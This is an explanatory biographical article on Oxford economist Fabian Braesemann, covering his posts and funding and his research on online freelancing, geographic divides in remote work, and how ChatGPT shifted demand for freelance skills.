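# Fabian Braesemann: career and research on online labour and AI

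## Who is Fabian Braesemann, and what posts has he held?

Fabian Braesemann is a Berlin-born economist and data scientist at the University of Oxford, where he is Departmental Research Lecturer in AI and Work at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII). He uses large data sets, many of them from the internet, to study work, markets and start-up companies. Readers who follow the debate on AI and jobs mostly know him from *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), a paper he wrote with five co-authors on how demand for freelancers shifted after the release of ChatGPT. It is listed first among the selected publications on *Dr Fabian Braesemann*, his page in the university's directory of experts. Journalists also consult him about AI and employment more generally. According to his profile under the OII's *Research Programme on AI & Work*, Reuters quoted him on 20 May 2026, as HSBC, Standard Chartered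 and other large banks began to signal job cuts that they tied to AI.

The OII, founded in 2001, is the university's research and teaching department for the social science of the internet. Braesemann's field there is social data science, which uses computational methods and large, mostly online data sets to study social and economic questions. The fullest account of his career is a 2022 German magazine profile from the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, *Analyse sozialer Daten prognostiziert die Zukunft* ("Analysis of social data predicts the future"). It describes the field as a mixture of statistics, computer science and social science. The field's data are what people leave online while doing something else, such as restaurant reviews and job adverts. Braesemann told the foundation that these data "lie by the roadside" and only have to be picked up.

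Much of his data comes from online labour platforms, websites where clients post jobs and freelancers apply for them and do the work remotely. The foundation put the number of people registered on these platforms worldwide at more than 160 million. The platforms are useful to researchers because a job usually begins with a public posting that names the task and the skills the client wants, whereas an ordinary employer's hiring decisions stay inside the firm.

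In an earlier Oxford Internet Institute (OII) profile, Braesemann was optimistic that big data sets and computation would let researchers describe, predict and manage social phenomena as accurately as processes in the natural sciences. That is an ambitious goal, because people can change their behaviour once they hear a prediction, and the current profile no longer includes the statement. He has also defended the field against the complaint that it is a form of snooping. In the 2022 profile, he found German suspicion of social data hard to understand. He granted that people can misuse such data and argued for regulation, because autocratic governments will exploit the data whether or not democracies learn how. The OII collects some of the data he works with, and some comes from the platforms, often anonymised.

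### Education and doctorate

Braesemann studied economics in Berlin, Warsaw and then Vienna. The Dieter Schwarz Stiftung names the Berlin university as the Technical University; other institutions' biographies of him give only the cities. His doctorate is from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, and the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin dates it to 2016 in *Fabian Braesemann, Dr*. He also worked as a data scientist while in Vienna. Neither the foundation nor HIIG names an employer, but HIIG mentions experience in both industry and universities, with data on subjects including marketing and political extremism.

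*How Behavioural Economics Relates to Psychology* (Braesemann, 2019) is a good example of his work as a doctoral student. In it, he counted citations to try to settle, or at least narrow, a dispute among economists about behavioural economics, the branch of the discipline that studies how real decisions depart from perfect rationality. Its leading figures present it as a reunion of economics with psychology, while sceptics reply that it borrowed a few findings and left the rest of economics unchanged.

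He used eleven surveys of the field's history to pick ten articles they treated as foundational, most of them by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky or Richard Thaler. He then collected every article in a set of leading journals between 1974 and 2013 that cited at least two of the ten. This gave him 122 articles from economics journals and 130 from psychology journals, and he added random samples of about the same size from the same journals for comparison. For each article, he measured how often it cited the other discipline and to what extent its authors came from outside the discipline.

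No database records what economists and psychologists trained in, so for the second measure Braesemann used their early publications as a stand-in. He took an author's first ten papers, subtracted the number in psychology from the number in economics, and divided by the total, so six economics papers and four psychology papers give a score of (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. He averaged these scores across each article's authors, giving the first author the most weight, and rescaled the result so that 0 means an article written wholly by insiders and 1 means an article written wholly by people from the other field.

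The results favoured the sceptics. In the 1980s, the behavioural economics articles cited psychology about one fifth as often as economics; after 2010, they cited it about one twentieth as often. Six of the 493 articles accounted for more than 40 per cent of the citations between the disciplines, and nearly all of their authors were established names such as Kahneman, Tversky, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. Braesemann concluded that a few prominent people had brought particular psychological findings into economics, and that economists then debated them largely among themselves.

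The result depends on which articles he included. The main sample contained only articles that cited the Kahneman and Tversky canon, which may make that circle look more central than it was. He also left out specialist outlets such as the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, where much of the mixing could have happened. Braesemann acknowledged that the findings rest on assumptions about data selection and asked others to test them. He reported that requiring one foundational citation instead of two would have produced a much larger sample, but with many articles that cited the most famous papers and had little to do with the subject.

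In the acknowledgements he writes that he developed the work during his PhD in Vienna, and he thanks Till Düppe and Hansjörg Klausinger for advice on earlier versions. The published text is later than the degree, since some of its citation counts date from August 2017. The paper is not about freelancers or AI, but he has kept using its method, which is to take a large body of records that someone else made for another purpose, turn it into a network or a set of counts, and use it to study a question that scholars had so far argued about in words. EconPapers' *Details about Fabian Braesemann*, a directory entry with a dated list of his papers, shows that he did the same in 2017 with Wikipedia, using it to measure how knowledge is spread across regions.

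### The posts at Oxford

Braesemann has held three posts at Oxford. He first worked as a data scientist at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), on projects about human development and labour markets. These included Rural Online Labour Markets, Big Data and Human Development, and Geonet, which examined the information economies then emerging in Sub-Saharan Africa. He then became a research fellow and data scientist in the Saïd Business School's Future of Real Estate Initiative, where he wrote about technology in the property market. After that, he returned to the OII as Departmental Research Lecturer in AI and Work.

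The dates of his posts are less complete than the titles. HIIG states that he has worked at Oxford since 2017, which fits the foundation's 2022 remark that he had been there for five years. No source gives a start or end date for the business school post, but 2020 is a fair guess for the middle of it, because his papers on property technology came out that year. The manuscript of the behavioural economics article, published in 2019, carries an OII address, which supports the order of posts given here.

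The evidence for the lectureship is better. The foundation's profile and Startupnight's *Dr. Fabian Braesemann*, the speaker page for a 2022 start-up event, already give him the title. He also spoke under it in Oxford on 26 January 2023, in a talk listed by OxTalks' *Dr Fabian Braesemann* as "Why the future of work is not remote". The programme on AI and Work began in October 2021. If the post came with the programme, as the post's name suggests, he took it up between that month and some point in 2022.

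| Post | Where | Dates | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | OII | From 2017 | HIIG states the year of arrival at Oxford; the end date is unknown |
| Research fellow and data scientist | Saïd Business School, Future of Real Estate Initiative | Around 2020 | Inferred from the dates of his property papers |
| Departmental Research Lecturer in AI and Work | OII | From 2021 or 2022; current in August 2026 | Start inferred; the Oxford Internet Institute listed him in the post in August 2026 |

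Some websites still list Braesemann at Saïd Business School. EconPapers gives it as his workplace in an entry last updated in May 2023, and his World Economic Forum page describes him as a research fellow in the school's real estate initiative. His profile on The Conversation lists the lectureship at the top and, at the foot, the research fellowship as running to the present. These listings are probably outdated rather than signs of a second job, since the OII's two profiles and the university's expert page all list the lectureship, and the older OII profile explicitly describes his time at the business school as past.

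As a lecturer, he teaches and does research. The OII has listed two courses under his name, an introduction to statistics for social scientists and one on social network analysis, and he has supervised master's students in social data science. He is also managing director of DWG, a Berlin data science company he co-founded, and leads the OII's Science of Startups Initiative. He writes for the German press as well, and his 2025 articles for *Focus Online* included one on how DeepSeek and ChatGPT would affect readers' careers.

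### Research associations

Besides his Oxford post, Braesemann has had ties to three research institutes, two of them current as of August 2026. He is an associated researcher at the Einstein Center Digital Future in Berlin and associate faculty at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, whose *Fabian Braesemann* page confirms both roles. Such titles usually mean a working connection rather than a salaried job, and the Hub introduces him as an Oxford lecturer.

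Braesemann is no longer associated with HIIG. The German version of his HIIG profile describes the association in the past tense and places him in the research area on innovation, entrepreneurship and society. HIIG gives no dates for the association. The work it lists includes a 2020 study of business-to-business platforms for small and medium-sized German firms, and an online "research sprint" on sustainable digital economies that he helped organise with the Digital Transformation Center Ghana in early summer 2022.

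The Vienna connection fits a change in how he presents his work. His older OII profile grouped all his research under "Science of Success", with questions such as which start-ups succeed and who gains from remote work. The current profile uses the heading of complexity economics, which treats an economy as a web of interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to infer from any one of them. The topics have changed less than the heading. Both profiles cover labour markets, platforms, start-ups and housing, and the current one adds legal networks.

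### Who pays for the work

The Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, the charitable foundation of the German entrepreneur Dieter Schwarz, funds research on AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII). The foundation and the university signed an agreement on 28 October 2021. In *Dieter Schwarz Foundation and Oxford announce major research collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2021), the OII described it as one of the largest single gifts to the department since 2001, without giving the amount. The gift was to pay for new posts and two research programmes, one on AI, government and policy and the other on AI and work. It also covered a collaboration with the Technical University of Munich's campus in Heilbronn, the foundation's home town, and an Oxford node of a global AI hub.

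The Oxford Internet Institute's *Research Programme on AI & Work* is meant to assess the risks of AI, including automation, management by algorithm and rising inequality, and its possible benefits, including higher productivity, new kinds of job and retraining. It supports projects by faculty members and doctoral students. Under the 2021 agreement, the Schwarz Associate Professor in AI and Work heads the programme, not Braesemann. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote a much-cited 2013 paper on how many jobs computers might take over, holds that post, according to the Guernsey Literary Festival's *Carl-Benedikt Frey* page.

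It is uncertain how much of Braesemann's salary the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung pays. The foundation states that its funding substantially supports his research and the OII as a whole. The 2021 announcement includes a promise of new posts but names only the two associate professorships. The foundation very probably pays for his lectureship, since the post has the programme's name in its title and appeared at about the same time, but this is an inference.

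Because the foundation funds Braesemann, the praise in its profile of him, which at one point compares his way with data to reading a crystal ball, is less reliable. The profile's career facts are more reliable, because those that other institutions also report all match, including the order of his studies, his Vienna doctorate and when he arrived in Oxford.

The OII lists the programme as running from October 2021 to October 2026, a period that is now over. The latest listing of Braesemann in the lectureship is from August 2026, shortly before the programme's listed end.

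## How did he come to study online labour, and with whom?

Online labour was one of Braesemann's subjects from the start at Oxford. His first Oxford publication on where online work happens was about programmers who answer strangers' questions online for free. Anyone can join in, so the question was whether contributors would come from everywhere. He and his colleagues later asked the same about paid freelancing.

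### Programmers and trust

Braesemann, Stoehr and Graham (2019), in *Global networks in collaborative programming*, mapped collaboration between users in different cities on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer website for programmers. They worked out the locations of more than two million users who had contributed between 2009 and 2017 (Braesemann and Stephany, 2020, *Why the Digital Society needs the Open Society*). Contributions clustered in the big cities of North America, Western Europe and South Asia. In 2009 most collaboration was between North American and European cities, but by 2017 India had become a hub too.

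Niklas Stoehr co-wrote several of Braesemann's early network studies. Mark Graham is an economic geographer and, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Mark Graham*, currently Professor of Internet Geography at the OII. He also directs Fairwork, a project that assesses how fairly companies treat their workers. He studies who gains and who loses as places become more dependent on digital systems, and he brought that interest to three of the papers described here.

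The map did not explain why some cities contribute so much more than others. In *Coding Together*, Stephany, Braesemann and Graham (2020) tested whether trust might be one reason. Answering a stranger's question for free requires some trust in other people, but reading the answer doesn't. If trust matters, people in more trusting places should write more on Stack Overflow but not visit it more.

They drew on more than 19 million contributions, restricted the analysis to 2014 and 2015, and added data on visits to the site. They measured trust using the World Values Survey, which records whether people think most others can be trusted. The main analysis compared 266 metropolitan areas in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. After adjusting for wealth, population and general interest in programming sites, they found that each additional percentage point in the share of trusting people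 was associated with about 1.7 per cent more contributions. They found no clear link between trust and visits.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The confidence interval for the trust effect runs from 0.1 to 3.34, so the true effect could be close to zero. The three got a similar pattern when they replaced trust with the share of people active in charities, which makes a fluke less likely. But they compared cities at one point in time, and trusting cities may differ from others in ways they didn't control for.

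Fabian Stephany, the first author, is an economist and, like Braesemann, a Departmental Research Lecturer at the OII. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *Fabian Stephany*, he leads the SkillScale project, which studies how new skills emerge, and is a fellow at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. He also worked with Braesemann on the earlier Wikipedia research. Stephany co-wrote eight of the ten journal articles and working papers that HIIG lists for Braesemann.

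### The Online Labour Index

Paid online work is hard to study because official statistics miss much of it, as Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain in *Online Labour Index*. Statistical agencies usually count anyone who works for at least an hour in a given day or week as employed, so the figures don't change when an employee takes a second job online. Some freelancers probably never report small earnings to the tax office. When they do, the statistics cannot separate online income from other casual income. National surveys also cover only one country at a time, whereas 89 per cent of transactions on one large platform crossed a border.

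The index, which Kässi and Lehdonvirta launched in 2016, avoids this problem by counting jobs instead of workers. Their software regularly collected the open jobs on five English-language platforms: Upwork, Freelancer, PeoplePerHour, Guru and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Together these received about 70 per cent of visits to online labour platforms. A job counts as new the first time the software detects it. They sorted the jobs into six occupational groups, such as software development and clerical work, and used the platforms that list clients' countries to estimate where demand came from.

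They knew they were missing some jobs, so they published an index, with May 2016 set to 100. By mid-January 2018 it had risen by about 21 per cent. That figure fairly measures the market's growth only if the share of jobs they missed stayed roughly constant.

In *Online Labour Index 2020*, Stephany, Kässi and colleagues (2021) worked with the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, to add three Spanish-language and three Russian-language platforms to the index. They found about 90 per cent more new projects in early 2021 than in mid-2016. In *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*, Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021) estimated that only about 19 million of the 163 million registered profiles had ever obtained work through a platform. About 5 million had completed at least ten projects or earned at least $1,000, so more postings do not mean that many people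 make a living this way.

Vili Lehdonvirta is an economic sociologist who studies how digital platforms are run and how they affect workers and businesses. He is now Professor of Technology Policy at Aalto University in Finland and an associate member of Oxford's sociology department, according to the Oxford Department of Sociology's *Vili Lehdonvirta*. It is less clear whether he is still a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, whose *Professor Vili Lehdonvirta* describes him as a former professor in the heading but a current one in the biography. Otto Kässi is a labour economist who specialises in the statistics of online labour markets. He was at Etla, an economic research institute in Helsinki, by 2020, and the Oxford Internet Institute now lists him as an external collaborator of Braesemann's research group.

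Kässi and Lehdonvirta thank Braesemann for comments and support, but he did not create the index. It let the group track over time a market that official statistics barely covered, but it could not show where in a country freelancers lived. To find that out, he and his co-authors needed records of completed jobs, which they obtained from a single platform.

### Could platforms bring work to the countryside?

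Since the 1960s, writers had predicted that telecommunications would let people work from anywhere, yet jobs kept moving to cities. Braesemann, Lehdonvirta and Kässi (2020), in *ICTs and the urban-rural divide*, argued that the predictions had overlooked trust. An employer needs to trust a distant stranger to deliver the work, and the stranger needs to trust the employer to pay. People who live near each other can rely on courts and shared acquaintances. Online labour platforms offer substitutes, such as ratings, dispute procedures and escrow, in which the platform holds the client's money until the freelancer has done the job.

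If these substitutes work, they should help most where local employers are scarce. The three therefore expected rural areas to supply more online work per head than cities. They also expected this work to be more skilled than local education levels would suggest, because specialists in small towns have few local clients and the most to gain from distant ones.

They tested this on all 362,989 projects transacted on one leading platform between March and August 2013. After filtering, freelancers in the United States accounted for 34,198 projects, which the researchers assigned to 3,052 counties by postcode. To estimate skill, they matched each type of job to an official occupation and scored it by the education of people in that occupation. Data entry scored 48 and web development 65. The score is rough because it treats qualifications as skills.

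Both predictions held. Metropolitan counties supplied most of the work, but rural counties supplied more per person. The statistical model predicts 10.0 projects for a metropolitan county and 16.8 for a rural one, about 67 per cent more, when factors such as population, income, education and broadband speed are set to their median values. Rural freelancers' work was also slightly more skilled on average, even though rural counties had lower education levels.

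However, only 21 per cent of rural counties had any online work, compared with 45 per cent of all counties, so the rural advantage came from about a fifth of rural counties. Rural counties with no online work tended to have the fewest people, the least education and the slowest internet, and many were farming regions that rising inequality had already hit hard.

It is also unclear whether the rural freelancers grew up in the area or moved there from a city, bringing their skills with them. The researchers thought that both groups were probably present. The difference matters for policy, because if the freelancers came from cities, platforms mainly help city professionals to move out and do much less for people who were already there. The researchers also stressed that six months of data could show correlations but not causes. The data were almost seven years old when the article appeared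 online in May 2020.

In an interview for the University of Oxford, Braesemann and Lehdonvirta said they were interested in online labour markets because many people might come to depend on them for income. They thought researchers needed to understand supply and demand in these markets if platforms were to help workers and not exploit them. Neither gave a personal reason. Braesemann's move from studying programmers to studying freelancers was less clear-cut than the publication dates suggest, since the journal received the urban-rural manuscript in December 2018, two months before the map of programmers came out.

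In the same interview, the two were less hopeful about the countryside than the article's main result might suggest. They said most online jobs go to big cities or places fairly near them, and urban specialists might pull further ahead as more work moved online.

### "The global polarisation of remote work"

*The global polarisation of remote work*, published in *PLOS ONE* in October 2022, extended the question from one country to 139. Braesemann was the first and corresponding author, and wrote it with Stephany, Ole Teutloff, Kässi, Graham and Lehdonvirta. The paper acknowledges support for him from the John Fell Oxford University Press Research Fund.

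Teutloff, a social data scientist, had already worked with Braesemann, Stephany and Stoehr in 2020 on the CoRisk-Index, which tracked how businesses in different industries assessed the risks of Covid-19. He co-founded DWG and is the first author of the 2025 freelancer study. He is now a postdoctoral visiting research fellow in Braesemann's group and a guest researcher at the Copenhagen Center for Social Data Science.

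The 2022 paper uses data on about 1.8 million jobs from 2013 to 2020 from one of the world's largest online labour platforms. The researchers began with projects whose identification numbers they already had and looked up the freelancers who had done them. They then retrieved those freelancers' jobs through the platform's data interface, including the pay and each freelancer's city and country. They used a mapping service to convert 66,085 town and city names, covering both clients and freelancers, into locations. They could then compare the jobs with regional statistics on income, education and internet access.

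The first divide is between countries. Freelancers in India, Pakistan, the Philippines, the United States and Bangladesh did more than half of all jobs. In 2020, almost every country in Europe and North America had at least ten projects per million people, but only 15 per cent of countries in Sub-Saharan Africa did. Average pay was above $30 an hour in the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, and about $6 in Bangladesh and the Philippines. Kenyans, however, took part at about the same rate as Americans, and South African freelancers earned about as much as Europeans.

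Places with more education and better internet connections also attracted more work, and many of the cheapest places have too little of either to compete. The team's model accounts for almost three quarters of the variation between countries in the number of projects and 44 per cent of the variation in hourly pay.

The second divide is between cities and the countryside, which the team measured mainly by comparing each country's capital region with its other regions. In the richer group of countries, which also included large emerging economies such as India and Brazil, capital regions had more than three times as many jobs per head, and freelancers there earned 24 per cent more an hour. In the Global South, capital regions had more than 15 times as many jobs per head, and freelancers there earned 53 per cent more. In HIIG's *The Anywhere Jobs are nowhere near* (2023), Stephany wrote that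 freelancers in London earned 22 per cent more than those in Wales, and that freelancers in Paris earned 40 per cent more than those in Normandy.

This result and the earlier American one can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Comparing capital regions with everywhere else groups New York and Bangalore with farming districts, so it is a poor test of whether small American counties do well for their size. It probably also understates the pull of big cities in countries where the capital is not the main business centre. The American study covered only one rich country over six months. The global result is better evidence about most of the world, and the high share of rural American counties with no online work fits it well.

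The third divide is between skills. Occupations based on computer skills paid about $16 to $17 an hour on average, and those based on language and writing paid $15 to $16. Clerical work and jobs based mainly on speaking paid $6 to $9. Pay varied more between occupations than between countries. The best-paid occupation was paralegal work, which requires knowledge of the client's legal system but not an exceptional amount of formal education. Voice work also paid well, because an American accent is hard for competitors to copy.

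Braesemann and colleagues argued that newcomers in crowded occupations face a race to the bottom. When clients cannot judge skill directly, they look at past jobs and ratings, so a beginner has to undercut everyone else to get started, which pushes pay down further. As evidence, they showed that past jobs predicted future ones more strongly in occupations with more competition. The race to the bottom is plausible, but the paper does not establish it, because they did not follow beginners to see whether they cut their prices. Past jobs also mattered more in better-paid occupations, which fits less well with an argument about cheap work.

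### Policy advice and the limits of one platform

The team warned that programmes that aim to bring online work to large numbers of people, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's Digital Jobs Africa and Kenya's Ajira Digital, would lower pay if they trained thousands of people for occupations that already have too many applicants. It advised governments to teach skills that are in demand, and to combine online work programmes with reliable internet and investment in local jobs. It also suggested shared workspaces where freelancers could meet and learn from one another.

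Their main proposal for platforms was a kind of apprenticeship, in which the platform would randomly assign first jobs to people with no record. They also wanted platforms to display qualifications more prominently, and public bodies to advertise short jobs on the platforms while promoting living wages. Apprenticeships would directly address the beginner's problem but do little about low pay in crowded occupations, because they would add competitors without adding work.

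It is much less certain how far the findings apply to remote work in general. The team treated the platform as a prototype of a fully remote labour market, since hiring, work and payment all happen online. They acknowledged that they had studied only one platform and did not know what share of the market their sample covered. They were still confident in the results because the pattern held in every year and agreed with earlier research.

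That is reasonable support for conclusions about online freelancing. Most remote workers, though, are not freelancers who bid against strangers around the world. An employee who moves to a village and keeps a job in the city needs no ratings and often keeps the same salary, and the data don't include such people. The team expected that they would struggle to make new professional contacts away from the city. This may be right, but the team inferred it from other research on cities, not from the 1.8 million jobs.

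In *New Oxford study reveals remote work failing to bridge the urban-rural divide*, his announcement of the paper to the press, Braesemann (2022) wrote that remote digital work was "exacerbating" the divide, a stronger claim than the paper made. The paper's data show a large gap that stayed much the same from 2013 to 2020. This is good evidence that online freelancing had not closed the gap, but not that it had widened it.

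## How did he come to study generative AI, and what did the research find?

Braesemann began studying AI through Stack Overflow, the programmers' forum whose contributors he had already mapped. Three years before ChatGPT, *The Evolution of Digital Technologies* (Braesemann, 2019) used the forum's questions to trace how machine learning had changed since 2008. He did this partly because economists expected machine learning to automate some work, but it was often unclear which technologies the term covered. People who plan investments or retraining need to know that.

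He took 119,926 questions that users had tagged "machine-learning" and looked at the other tags on each one, such as Python. He linked two tags if their lift was above 1, meaning they appeared together more often than chance would predict. Lift is P(A and B) divided by P(A) × P(B). If 10 per cent of questions carry tag A and 20 per cent carry tag B, then 2 per cent would be expected to carry both by chance. If 4 per cent actually do, the lift is 2.

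In the network for 2008 to 2010, the programming languages Python, R, Java and MATLAB had similar positions. By 2019 the network was much larger and Python dominated it, as programmers turned to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, often with Python tools. Every question in the data had the machine-learning tag, so the analysis is better evidence of how the field itself changed than of how fast it grew compared with other programming. It was a short conference abstract and did not measure effects on jobs.

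### How the 2025 freelancer study worked

He turned to those effects after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) examines how demand for freelancers changed after the release. Teutloff is the first author, and the corresponding author is R. Maria del Rio-Chanona of University College London, who studies how technology changes work. The other authors are Johanna Einsiedler, Otto Kässi, Braesemann and Pamela Mishkin, who worked at OpenAI but took part in a personal capacity. OpenAI also gave the team access to its models. Neither the paper nor the press release specifies Braesemann's contribution.

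The study covers January 2021 to September 2023. The team used more than 3 million job postings from one large platform, which asked to remain anonymous. The Online Labour Index project had been recording new jobs there for years.

The team first grouped the postings by skill. Clients tag each job with the skills they want, usually about five. Counting tags would be unreliable because the platform renames them. "News writing style", for example, became "news writing". The team therefore used a language model to convert each list of tags into numbers that reflect its meaning, so that similar lists end up close together. A second algorithm then sorted neighbouring postings into 286 groups, which the team merged into 116 skill clusters.

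Next, they sorted the clusters by what ChatGPT could do when it came out. Work is substitutable if a non-expert with a language model can do it about as well as an expert. It is complementary if a non-expert can't, but an expert can use the model to at least halve the time without a serious loss of quality. The remaining work is unaffected.

Two of the authors labelled the clusters by hand and settled on 55 labels they were confident about. They used these to refine the instructions for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which then labelled the full set. The authors reviewed all its labels and changed those they disagreed with. They ended up with 12 substitutable clusters, mostly writing and translation, and 59 complementary ones, many of them in software development. The 45 unaffected clusters included a lot of graphic design, since the first ChatGPT could not make images. At best, GPT-4o's labels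 matched the authors' on 93 per cent of the 55 clusters. This probably overstates its accuracy, because those were the clear cases and the authors had used them to refine the instructions.

Finally, the team used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare weekly postings before and after ChatGPT's release, with the unaffected clusters as the control group. The method works only if all three groups would have kept moving in parallel without ChatGPT. Nobody can check that directly, but the groups did move almost in parallel before the release. The team also ran the analysis with a false release date, 30 May 2022, and found no effect.

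### What happened to demand

After the release, substitutable clusters had 24 per cent fewer postings than if they had followed the unaffected ones. The fall was mostly in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less. For longer jobs, the estimated falls were smaller and not statistically significant. Complementary clusters as a whole showed no significant change relative to unaffected ones.

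The 24 per cent fall is relative to the trend in unaffected clusters, and Teutloff and colleagues made a slip when they worked out how far substitutable postings had actually fallen. Their model's coefficient for the unaffected clusters is +0.16, a rise of 17 per cent. The extra change for substitutable clusters is −0.28, which means 24 per cent fewer postings than if they had risen by the same 17 per cent. They subtracted one percentage from the other and got a fall of 7 per cent. Because the model uses logarithms, the coefficients have to be added before they are converted to percentages. This gives −0.12, a fall of about 11 per cent in a typical substitutable cluster.

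The same calculation for each level of experience that clients asked for gives these approximate changes:

| Type of cluster | All postings | Novice | Intermediate | Veteran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | +17% | +34% | +14% | +19% |
| Complementary | +12% | +14% | +11% | +14% |
| Substitutable | −11% | +11% | −14% | −12% |

One of the study's best-known findings is that demand for novice freelancers in complementary work fell by about 15 per cent relative to unaffected work, a statistically significant difference. Novice postings in complementary clusters still seem to have grown, but much more slowly than elsewhere. The team suggested that firms needed fewer junior freelancers because their own junior staff could now do more with AI, but they had no data on firms' staff to test this.

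Individual clusters varied a lot. Relative to unaffected work, postings for writing "About us" pages fell by 59 per cent, and those for blog writing, the largest of the affected clusters, by 20 per cent. Translation between Western European languages fell by 23 per cent, but Arabic and Hebrew held up better, which fits the models' weaker performance in those languages. Work on AI-powered chatbots rose by 179 per cent. The paper reports a rise in machine learning work of 24 per cent in its abstract and introduction but 29 per cent in its results. The authors advised caution about single clusters because some were already on their own trends before ChatGPT, and a few large changes will occur by chance among 71 estimates.

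The team found little sign that postings fell because of a change among freelancers, such as good ones leaving and clients giving up looking. Clients' stated budgets did not change significantly. The number of applicants per substitutable job rose by about 22 per cent relative to unaffected work, roughly as expected if the same people were competing for fewer jobs.

### The press release and the study's limits

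The publicity was less careful than the paper. Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, a version of the Oxford press release, states that experienced workers suffered the largest fall in demand for substitutable work. The estimated relative falls are 26 per cent for experienced workers and 17 per cent for novices, but the paper reports that novices did not differ significantly from the other two groups. The release also gives 50 per cent for "About us" pages and 30 per cent for Western languages, where the paper gives 59 and 23.

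The release also reported that overall demand for freelancers had grown since ChatGPT came out. The German technology site heise online went further with its headline, *Artificial intelligence creates jobs for freelancers*. The study supports this claim for chatbots and machine learning. It cannot support it for freelancing as a whole, because much of the growth was in unaffected clusters, where the method assumes that ChatGPT did not change demand.

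That assumption also weakens the main result. If clients who saved money on writing spent some of it on design, the control group grew because of ChatGPT, and the 24 per cent estimate is too high. The study also has no data on freelancers' pay, so it could have missed a fall in pay. It covers only one platform for less than a year after the release. Its labels reflect ChatGPT as it was in November 2022, so some work labelled complementary may now be substitutable.

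The team nevertheless expected ordinary labour markets to follow similar patterns more slowly. Freelance postings are good evidence of how clients behave when they can change their minds within a week, but employers with permanent staff face different costs.

### What later studies add

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports falls of 20 to 50 per cent in platform demand for substitutable skills. Teutloff co-wrote the review and the range is the same as in the freelancer study's abstract, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The review is more useful on novices, for whom it describes the evidence from online postings as mild and the evidence from surveys, payment records and administrative data as stronger. American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13 per cent, while effects in Denmark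 were below 1 per cent. The Danish result is a reason to doubt that demand will soon fall in every labour market as it has on freelancing platforms.

Staff of OpenAI and Upwork, a large freelancing platform, published more recent data in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in the results, since OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork needs clients to keep hiring people.

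They compared 63 kinds of work to see whether those relatively common in ChatGPT conversations had lost share among Upwork postings between early 2023 and late 2025. Simple substitution fitted 43 of them, which were either common on ChatGPT and losing share or rare on ChatGPT and gaining it. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern. Content writing was among the kinds that most clearly lost share. Its postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall, which implies that the total was also falling. The 2025 study found growth in most kinds of work, so either the market began shrinking after mid-2023 or the two data sets come from different platforms.

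Graphic design had almost the same share of postings in early 2026 as a year earlier, and video and animation gained share, even though AI could by then produce both images and video. This suggests that freelance work in a field doesn't necessarily disappear as soon as AI can produce something in it. But the comparison is only descriptive, and a field can lose jobs while keeping its share of a shrinking market.

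Chin and colleagues also found that fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52 per cent higher than for other projects of the same kind in the same month, but hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher. Freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. AI work seems to have brought larger projects much more than higher hourly pay.

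Job postings can't show what happened to the freelancers themselves, so the report cites two other studies. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that employment and earnings fell among freelancers in the more exposed categories. Yiu and colleagues (2026) found that exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts, although specialised skills made the move harder.

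### Types of ChatGPT user

Braesemann has also studied people who use AI. With Christoph Gerling, a doctoral researcher at HIIG, and Timm Teubner, a professor at the Technical University of Berlin, he surveyed early ChatGPT users in April 2023 for *Who uses general-purpose AI?* (Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann, 2026). He presented the project in a June 2024 talk, *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Braesemann, Gerling and Teubner, 2024), as a step towards getting generative AI into workplaces.

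They first screened 1,000 people on a paid survey site who said they could program, then invited back the 565 who used ChatGPT at least monthly. After quality checks, 344 remained. These people rated statements about ChatGPT on a seven-point scale, and the researchers reduced the answers to six dimensions, including usefulness, trust, privacy concerns and how human the tool feels. They then used an algorithm to sort the respondents into four types:

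- AI Enthusiasts (25.6 per cent) find ChatGPT useful, trust it most and are the most likely to feel some human connection with it.
- Naïve Pragmatists (20.6 per cent) value its usefulness and convenience and worry little about privacy.
- Cautious Adopters (35.5 per cent) see moderate benefits and have the highest privacy concerns.
- Reserved Explorers (18.3 per cent) trust it least and see the least use for it in their jobs.

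One statistical test favoured nine groups, but the researchers chose four because other tests supported that number and nine would be hard to use in practice. The four types are therefore better read as a convenient summary than as naturally distinct kinds of people. Two thirds of the participants were 25 or younger, 88 per cent lived in Europe and all said they could program, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT's users today.

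### How programming technologies compete

In the other recent study, *The innovation dynamics of programming technologies*, Braesemann returned to Stack Overflow with first author Conrad Borchers, a former OII master's student who is now a doctoral candidate at Carnegie Mellon University. They asked how competition affects which technologies grow. The 2019 analysis had linked tags that appeared on the same question. This time, they linked technologies whose use rose and fell together, and treated a rise in one alongside a fall in another as a sign of competition.

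Braesemann (2025) explained the results in *Survival of the fittest*, a blog post of 10 December 2025. They draw on more than 22 million questions from 2008 to 2022. Technologies that reached the top 100 tended to rise together with other new ones while older, popular ones declined. For example, Apple's programming language Swift grew as Objective-C faded. Braesemann linked this to "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new products and firms grow by destroying old ones.

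The pattern fits that idea, but questions on a forum are an imperfect measure of use. Programmers may still use an old language every day but no longer ask about it because the forum already has answers to most of their questions.

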